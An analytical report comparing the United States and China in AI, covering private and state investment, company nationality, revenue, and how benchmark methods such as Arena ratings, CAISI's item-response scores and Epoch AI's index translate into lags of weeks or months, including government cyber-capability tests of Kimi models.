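The United States leads China by much more in private investment than in compute. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one. The ratio of compute located in the two countries is only about seven to one. Some of the difference arises because the investment figures cover a single year, while the compute has built up since 2022. The investment figures also omit a good deal of AI spending in both countries that never passes through a private investment round.

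### What counts as private investment

Stanford HAI takes its figures from Quid, a data company that records deals involving AI companies. Quid recorded $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025 across private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. The figures for the United States and China cover only private investment, such as venture capital, in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. By that definition, the world total was $344.7 billion, and American companies received 83% of it.

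A few very large deals account for much of the American total. Quid counted 5,505 private deals worldwide, and 28 of them exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times as large as all private AI investment in China. The US lead is smaller by number of companies, at about twelve to one (1,953 newly funded American companies against 161 Chinese ones). The investment lead also reached its current size only recently. From 2013 to 2024, American companies attracted about four times as much investment as Chinese ones ($471 billion against $119 billion).

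The choice of database can also matter. For 2025, PitchBook (2026), another data company, counted $10.5 billion of venture capital for Chinese AI companies, fairly close to Quid's figure. Counts for early 2026 differ much more. PitchBook had recorded $9.1 billion in China by April 12, but Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports more than $16.2 billion for the first quarter alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion that quarter, which is 19 times as much as all of China's AI startups by PitchBook's count and 11 times as much by the Bamboo Works figure.

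Private investment figures exclude money that companies raise on a stock exchange, which counts as a public offering. This especially affects China's 2026 figures. Leading developers such as Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised about 9 billion yuan privately in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors and stock listings combined, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

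### Company budgets and state money

Companies like Google and ByteDance can build data centres without venture capital by using their earnings or borrowing, and Quid's private investment series excludes both. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by a research firm that follows China's economy, estimates that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion, about six times the Chinese figure.

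In August, BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, quoted an earlier Rhodium estimate that put the ratio at about ten to one for 2025. The two estimates are consistent only if American spending grew by about a sixth in 2026 while Chinese spending doubled. That seems unlikely during an American building boom, so they probably cover different things. Neither includes the rent that Chinese companies pay for chips abroad, because the owners of those chips bear the cost of buying them.

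The Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds, which are supposed to earn a return and support official priorities. According to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, their money comes mainly from government budgets, including taxes and land sales, and from state-owned companies and banks. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. It therefore warns that private investment figures probably understate China's spending.

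There are two rough ways to correct the 2025 ratio for this. One is to spread the $184 billion evenly over 24 years, which gives $7.7 billion a year and would raise China's total from $12.4 billion to $20.1 billion. The other uses a Rhodium estimate, quoted by 凤凰网, that state funds and related institutions supply about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. If that share also held in 2025, and Quid counted only the other 75%, the total would be $16.5 billion.

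| What the comparison counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| The same, with state money at 25% of China's total | $285.9 billion | $16.5 billion | 17 |
| The same, with an average year of guidance funds | $285.9 billion | $20.1 billion | 14 |
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |
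| Private investment 2013–25, plus all guidance-fund money | $757.3 billion | $315.8 billion | 2.4 |

The last row probably overstates China's position. It includes state money from as far back as 2000, and the guidance-fund estimate covers AI companies identified by keywords in business registrations, which may include firms that Quid would leave out. For a single year, state funds narrow the gap much less than company budgets do. State funds also go disproportionately into hardware. In chips and servers, state-backed investors supply 47% of the money and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%.

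Adding investment to infrastructure spending would count the same dollar several times, because investors give money to OpenAI, which pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle spends it on chips. The six-to-one ratio in infrastructure spending seems a much better guide to how much AI capacity each country is building than the 23-to-one ratio in private investment, which depends heavily on how companies in each country raise money.

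### Whose money it is

Investment databases normally assign a deal to the country of the company that receives the money, mostly for practical reasons. A funding round has one recipient but may have twenty investors, who seldom disclose how much each paid. Many of those investors are funds, which manage money for pension schemes, governments and wealthy families in several countries. Using the recipient's country also makes sense for measuring where the money will pay for researchers and computing, but it does not show who could withdraw the funding.

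An investment that looks private in a database may contain state money. WireScreen (2026), a company that maps Chinese corporate ownership, found that eighteen government bodies together held 18.1% of Moonshot AI's Beijing company. Their stakes ranged from 7.4% for the national pension fund to 0.1% for a district asset office. None of these bodies appeared on the company's share register, and WireScreen found them only by tracing each fund back to its investors, which takes a lot of work. Adding guidance funds to the private total could therefore count some state money twice.

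SoftBank, a Japanese company, led OpenAI's $40 billion round and agreed to supply about $30 billion of it. If Quid assigned that $30 billion to the investor's country, the American investment total for 2025 would fall by only a tenth, to about $256 billion. Japan's would rise from $1.1 billion to about $31 billion, and Japan would replace China in second place.

Gulf states have also put money into American AI. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in launching Stargate, a venture that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the $13 billion round that Anthropic closed in September 2025. American AI therefore depends somewhat on events in the Gulf. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf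 investment in AI but would probably not derail the building of new compute.

American money has gone into foreign AI companies too. The US venture capital firm Benchmark led a 2025 round in Manus, a Chinese-founded startup, at a valuation of about $500 million. But US rules in force since January 2025 bar American investors from many Chinese AI and chip deals, and China has begun to impose its own restrictions (Lazarus, 2026, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*). DeepSeek took its first outside investment from the Chinese government. New capital for China's private markets now comes mainly from state-backed investors using yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). Assigning each deal to the investor's country would therefore change China's total less and less, while the American total includes more foreign money than it used to.

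### Three companies that belong to several countries

Assigning a deal to the recipient's country works only if the recipient has one. The table applies the attribution rules to three companies. The origin rule covers only people and models, so the table counts a company's origin as the country where its founders started it.

| Company | Location | Ownership | Origin | Who can give it orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
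| Google DeepMind | UK, with many staff in the US | US | UK | Alphabet, Google's parent |
| Mistral | France | France, with Dutch and US minority shareholders | France | Its own board |
| Manus, January to August 2026 | Singapore | US | China | Meta on paper, Chinese regulators in practice |

The use rule would divide each company among the countries of its customers, so it doesn't help much in deciding where a company belongs.

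DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an American research group, to form Google DeepMind, and kept the headquarters in London. The lab counts as entirely American by ownership, though much of it counts as British by location. Its budget comes from its parent rather than from funding rounds, so the $5.9 billion in private AI investment that Stanford HAI reports for Britain in 2025 leaves out what is probably the country's most important AI laboratory.

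Alphabet can decide what the lab works on, which models it releases and whether its jobs stay in London. The British government can regulate what the lab does in Britain, and under a 2021 law it can block foreign takeovers of AI companies. But the law applies only to deals from November 2020 onwards, so the government cannot use it to undo the sale to Google.

**Mistral.** Three French researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. ASML received about 11% of the shares. Other shareholders include Nvidia and the American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and General Catalyst.

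Counting by location or origin assigns all of Mistral to France. Counting by ownership does the same if the rule looks for a parent company, because Mistral has none. Fractional counting by shareholding would assign part of it to the Netherlands and the United States. None of the Dutch or American shareholders can direct Mistral alone, although Nvidia has some influence because it supplies chips. The rule for assigning money matters more, because the round was worth about $2 billion, nearly half of the $4.4 billion of private AI investment that Quid counted in France in 2025, and most of that $2 billion was Dutch.

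Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company on December 29 for more than $2 billion, more than all private AI investment in Singapore that year.

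Chinese authorities began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus soon after it was announced. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). By early May 2026 Beijing had blocked the deal on national security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, reportedly ordered the purchase reversed (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*).

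On August 11 Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that some users had created since Meta's purchase. The founders were back in charge by September, but ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent was in talks that could make it the largest shareholder (China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026)).

In little more than a year, Manus went from being Chinese under every rule to Singaporean by location and American by ownership, and it could become partly Chinese-owned again. While Meta owned it, neither location nor ownership counted it as Chinese, yet the companies obeyed China's order. China's leverage probably came from the company's origin, because the founders had built the product there and a government can pressure people and businesses that still have ties to the country. One case doesn't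 show how often this would work, and even *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called the reversal rare.

### What customers pay

Investment reflects what investors expect a company to earn, while revenue measures what customers already pay it. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The figures are annualised (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve). Anthropic earns about $65 billion a year and OpenAI $40 billion. According to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese summary of Epoch AI's report, ByteDance earns $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.8 billion, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

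This comparison covers only eight companies, so it doesn't measure the two countries' AI industries as a whole. It excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta in the US and Tencent and Baidu in China, and the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, which are only part of their AI business. Some of the estimates are also uncertain. Rhodium's figure for DeepSeek is $500 million, half of Epoch AI's (China Money Network, *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue*, 2026), though the difference hardly changes the six-company total.

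Revenue figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Zhipu's revenue grew about twentyfold between January and August.

A company can look quite different when measured by revenue than by investment. Rhodium calculates that investors value Anthropic at 21 times its annual revenue, OpenAI at 34 times, Moonshot AI at 50 times and DeepSeek at 163 times. Using Epoch AI's revenue figure would cut DeepSeek's multiple to about 80, still far above those of the American companies. Relative to their revenue, Chinese companies do not seem to lack investors' confidence.

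Low prices are one reason for the revenue gap. Most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, compared with $2 to $4 for the top Claude models and $1 to $2 for high-end GPT models, according to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) of Rhodium's report. If Chinese companies charged a fifth as much as American ones for each task, a tenth of the revenue would mean half as many tasks. Subscriptions complicate this calculation because they bring in much of the revenue, but the gap in use is clearly not the same size as the gap in revenue.

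Many Chinese chatbot users pay nothing. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, has more than 200 million users a day but earns less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions. ByteDance can afford this because its video app Douyin takes in an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising. Free users are common in the United States as well. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, compared with 6% for MiniMax's apps. But ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, while a subscription to Zhipu's chatbot costs 79 yuan (about $12).

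Chinese companies also lose revenue by releasing their models' weights, because other companies can then sell access to the same models. Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash on August 26, 2026, and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twelve competitors were selling it there a day later, and 26 by September 15, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model rose by 17%, but Zhipu's sales volume fell by 70%.

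Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. The rest goes to the companies that host them, so when an American cloud company sells access to a Chinese model, the revenue counts as American. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, is trying to collect a share of what hosts earn from its Kimi K3 model. The model's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. If they agree, that share would count as Chinese revenue, without any change in who uses the model or where it runs.

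## Testing models: how large is the gap between countries?

Customers choose a model partly for its price, so revenue is a poor guide to its capability. Most claims that one country is ahead rest instead on tests of the models. Each test scores a single model, so measuring a gap between countries requires choosing a model to represent each country, choosing the tests, and deciding whether to express the difference in points or months. Depending on these choices, estimates of the gap for the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranged from about five weeks to more than seven months.

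### Votes on which answer is better

Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. In March 2026 the best US model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, which Stanford's AI Index reported as a 2.7% gap.

That percentage, the 39-point difference divided by 1,464, has no meaning because a rating of zero on this scale doesn't stand for zero ability. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating and the predictions would stay the same, but the gap would become 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would make it 8.4%.

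The 39 points themselves do have a meaning. On Arena's scale, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Excluding ties, voters should prefer the US model's answer about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were level. This small lead in popularity could hide a larger lead in ability. Many requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, which pushes the result towards 50%. On hard requests, few voters can check whether a long proof or program is correct.

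### Tests with right answers

The US government's testing institute, CAISI, avoids both problems by using tasks with answers it can check. Its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. CAISI treats each AI model as a student. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

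p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A model with a higher θ has better odds of success on every task, and by the same factor. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

CAISI sets the scale so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12. If DeepSeek's model solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. If DeepSeek's model succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 9. Easy tests therefore make countries look nearly equal. On the three mathematics competitions in the evaluation, DeepSeek's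 model scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%.

CAISI's 460 points and Arena's 39 are not directly comparable. Both scales convert points to odds in nearly the same way, but Arena's are the odds of winning a vote against the other model, and CAISI's are the odds of solving a task.

To convert points to months, CAISI looked for the US model that performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Some of CAISI's results show where the two pictures diverge:

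| Test | Access to the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Built from a university's challenge platform | 71% | 46% | 32% |

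DeepSeek's model is within five points of Opus 4.6 on the first two tests and at least 14 points behind on the others. DeepSeek's report left out the last three tests. Developers naturally publish the tests on which their models do well, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results.

A tester who fixes the list of tests in advance can't choose them by their results, but the list may still favor one country's models. CAISI gives five fields equal weight, so hacking counts as much as all of the natural sciences, and a tester can know beforehand which fields suit American models. DeepSeek's hacking score is also an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

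Readers may also suspect CAISI of bias, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department and its work is supposed to help advance American leadership in AI. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary said the results showed that "American AI dominates". However, some of CAISI's later findings favour DeepSeek. In 2025 it reported that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest US equivalent on five of seven tests.

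A more technical complaint is that a single capability score hides too much, since V4 Pro does nearly as well as the best US model in mathematics but far worse on puzzles. CAISI chose the simplest version of the method because it predicts results well, and it publishes the separate scores too. To avoid accidentally handicapping the Chinese model, CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

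The best reply to most of these objections is that Epoch AI placed V4 Pro at almost the same level, using a set of tests that only partly overlaps with CAISI's. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. However, another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher than V4 Pro, at 151.0. The difference is within the margin of error, but CAISI called V4 Pro only the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so the lag for that model isn't necessarily the lag for China.

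### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests. Its formula resembles CAISI's but gives each test two parameters: the capability a model needs to score 50%, and how steeply scores rise around that level. The second parameter gives more weight to tests that separate similar models well. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless, as they are on Arena.

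Epoch AI found, using data through December 2025, that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch defines the lag on a given day as the time since the best US model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

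Epoch AI updated the scores in September 2026. Applying the same rule to them gives the following gaps:

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (124.6) | GPT-4o (128.8) | 4.2 | 14.0 |
| April 24, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| July 15, 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 8.9 | 7.1 |
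| July 16, 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| September 1, 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Between May 2024 and April 2026, the gap in points more than doubled, but the lag in months fell by almost two-thirds because the frontier was moving faster. The lag is roughly the gap divided by the frontier's speed. US models improved little in the 14 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even a small gap put China more than a year behind. Since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that ability. A seven-point gap equals a lag of 14 months at the slower speed and six months at the faster one.

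The two measures also respond to different events. A new US model widens the gap in points on the day it comes out but leaves the lag unchanged, because it doesn't change the date on which the US passed China's current level. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. From April to mid-July 2026, the gap in points shrank while the lag grew. Then the release of Kimi K3 cut the lag by almost three months overnight. Anyone who quotes a single lag should therefore give its date, and an average over a year or more is a better guide to how the countries compare.

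Whether to measure the gap in points or months depends on the purpose. Points measure how much better the leading model is today, which matters most to someone choosing a model or defending a network against one, while months measure how long ago the United States reached China's current level.

Even the historical range is uncertain. The updated scores put DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, above every US model except OpenAI's o1, released five weeks earlier. Under Epoch AI's rule, the lag at that point was about one month, well below the published minimum of four. The earlier calculation probably used a higher score for one of o1's predecessors.

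A model's nationality causes less trouble here than a chip's or a company's, except in the case of Google DeepMind. The data behind Epoch AI's seven-month average list its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, while a dataset from May 2026 lists them under the United States alone. If they counted as British, Britain would have had the world's best model for about three weeks in late 2025, between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and China's lag behind the United States in April 2026 would have been 4.4 months instead of 5.2.

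### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 revived the claim that China had caught up. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Within days of Kimi K3's release, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 applied several methods to the model in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

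One of them used the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company. The version in the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* combines ten tests, including tests on coding, scientific problems and factual knowledge.

| Method | How far Kimi K3 was behind in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 tests | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and of Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
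| Intelligence Index, nearest US models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index, fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest US models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Still behind a seven-month-old US model |

The rows for the nearest US models give a range because no US model has the same score as Kimi K3. On the ECI, K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models makes the estimate less sensitive to when individual models were released, but it also hides a break in the trend if K3 was one. The ECI rows use a preliminary score of 155.5, which Epoch AI later raised to 157.3. The new score is still between the same two US models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not change, but the trend estimate would probably fall a little.

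Most of the difference between the two indexes comes from what they measure. Tests of AI agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count, and the index doesn't account for how hard each test is. Moonshot's own list had a similar emphasis, with 24 of its 35 tests on agents or images and none on hacking. These abilities are useful, so the index may describe everyday work well. K3 beat every US model on a leaderboard where people vote on web pages built by models. The ECI seems the better guide to general capability because it estimates the tests' difficulty from the data and depends less on how someone chose to weight them.

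These lags are all backward-looking. A forward-looking lag, the time China will take to reach the current US level, can be longer. The same analyst estimated that Chinese models would need about 11 months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released that month to selected organisations. For Moonshot alone, whose models were improving faster than the Chinese average, the estimate was 8.6 months. Someone who wants to know how long an American advantage will last needs a forward-looking lag, but calculating one requires a forecast.

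### Hacking tests

The widest gap appeared in a hacking test that two government bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran on K3 in July. The leading US models averaged 76.2% on the test, ExploitBench, and K3 scored 32.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Models had to develop working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, with credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the last and most dangerous stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

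In a second test, models had to break into a simulated company network, an attack that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best US models did so in six or seven.

These results come from a small number of tests, all in one field. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted K3 limited what the institutes could run. The institutes also switched off the US models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. This is reasonable for comparing what the two countries can build, but it overstates the gap in what the public can use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

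Despite the gap of 44 percentage points, the lag in cyber is also a matter of months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July before the institute had tested K3's weights, estimated that two other Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month estimate from simulated networks, where models have to follow a plan for much longer. AISI considered the network evidence weaker because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also warned that US models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and that Chinese models might not make similar ones.

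Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released its weights on November 4. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in December it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three new and better defended networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. The two models were released between four and five months apart, and AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

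The December result may even understate what Moonshot can do, because the company said it had cut data about hacking before releasing the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Moonshot needed at most six and a half months to match Mythos Preview in this field, about two months less than the forecast of 8.6 months. However, the forecast was for general capability, and no comparable result exists for K3.1 Pro there.

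### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a moving scale

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October and came fourth, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Claude Opus 5.5 was only three points ahead at 58, and the older K3 scored 44 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*).

*Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports that five weeks before, K3 had 57 points on the same index, three fewer than Claude Fable 5. The same model scored lower in October, most likely because the company that runs the index had replaced some of the tests with harder ones, as it does from time to time. A reader who compared K3's 57 in September with K3.1 Pro's 55 in October would wrongly conclude that Moonshot's new model was worse, when it scored 11 points higher than K3 on the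 October version.

By December, K3.1 Pro's score had fallen to 46 or 47 points, 11 or 12 behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Better US models could have widened the gap but could not have lowered K3.1 Pro's score, so the index must have changed again. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the gap's growth from three points to 11 or 12 came from new competitors and how much from new tests. The same article cites another index, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed US model after 93 days.

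By autumn 2026, China's estimated lag was about three months on the Progress Index and four to five months on AISI's hacking tests. Epoch AI's September scores gave a lag of six months, but they predate K3.1 Pro, which would presumably have reduced it.

### Leaked tests, effort and unreleased models

If the questions in a public test end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by memorizing the answers. Developers can also tune a model to the kinds of task in well-known tests without copying any questions. Either would make a country look closer to the frontier than it is. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, tend to do worse on private tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this pattern, with large deficits on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

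Leakage can't be the whole explanation, though. V4 Pro also scored poorly on CAISI's hacking test, which draws on an existing challenge platform. The private tests in CAISI's list are harder than the public ones, and some involve longer tasks, so they would show a larger gap even if no questions had leaked.

The choice of tests can also affect comparisons between Chinese models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which was less than three months old. On Epoch AI's index, it scored 6.5 points higher than V3.1, as much as the frontier gains in five or six months.

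Scores also depend on how much computing power a tester lets each model use. Models usually do better when they can write out more reasoning before answering, and developers offer several levels of effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 87 million for the median model. A user who limited its output would get worse results.

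Testers usually allow every model the same number of tokens, but token prices vary widely between companies. In AISI's simulated network, a full attempt cost about $85 with the American model Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Giving both models the same budget in dollars would narrow the gap on tasks that V4 Pro solves occasionally, but would do little on tasks where it always gets stuck at the same point. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

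Companies also have models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited release, and it still has no official score on Epoch AI's index. Unreleased models affect a backward-looking lag only if they are close to the Chinese model's level. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview would not have changed K3's lag.

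Delays before release affect the gap measured by release dates. Suppose a US lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, after two months of safety tests, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one in June and releases it at once. The release dates are three months apart, but the Chinese lab was five months behind. scaling01 suggests that, because US labs test more thoroughly, the true lag could be about a month longer than release dates show. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those.

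A small lag doesn't necessarily mean that a country could have reached the same level on its own, because some Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

### Open models and closed ones

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, and the best US models are closed, so comparing the two countries' best models also means comparing open models with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May that, in the first five months of 2026, the best open models were eight points and an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The gap between Chinese and US models was similar over the same period.

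The four-month lag depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was clearly better after allowing for errors in the scores. If it had required the open model to score higher, the lag would have been six months. At a rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months.

To find out whether nationality or openness accounts for the gap, one can compare models that differ in only one of them. Epoch AI's scores allow this for the end of September 2025:

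| | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | gpt-oss-120b: 140.7 | GPT-5: 150.0 |
| China | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: 145.0 | Qwen3-Max: 143.8 |

In the usual comparison, between GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model, the United States led by 5.0 points. The US led by 6.2 points among closed models, while China led by 4.3 among open ones. China's best closed model was no better than its best open one, so openness alone probably doesn't explain why China was behind. But the score for Qwen3-Max is very uncertain, with a range from 140.5 to 157.8, and data from a single date isn't enough to be sure.

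The US deficit in open models seems to be a choice, since the companies that made the best closed models could have released much better open ones. OpenAI made both of the US models in the table. The pattern still held late in 2026. Amazon's open model Ergo, released in December, matched Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index after a lag of 177 days. That is almost twice the 93 days EconoTimes reports for K3.1 Pro, though the two lags are measured against different US models.

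The United States leads for companies that can pay for any model, but the best choice has usually been a Chinese model for those that need to run it on their own computers or fear losing access to an American service.

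## Open weights and distillation: whose model is it?

Comparisons of test scores usually assign a model to the home country of the company that released it. That is harder to justify when an American company adapts a Chinese model and sells it under its own name, or when a Chinese lab trains its model on an American model's answers. Even a simple count of each country's important models depends on the rules for assigning joint work and the work of foreign subsidiaries.

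### Counting notable models

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models. Its staff choose models by hand if they advanced the state of the art, were historically important or attracted many citations. From this database, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

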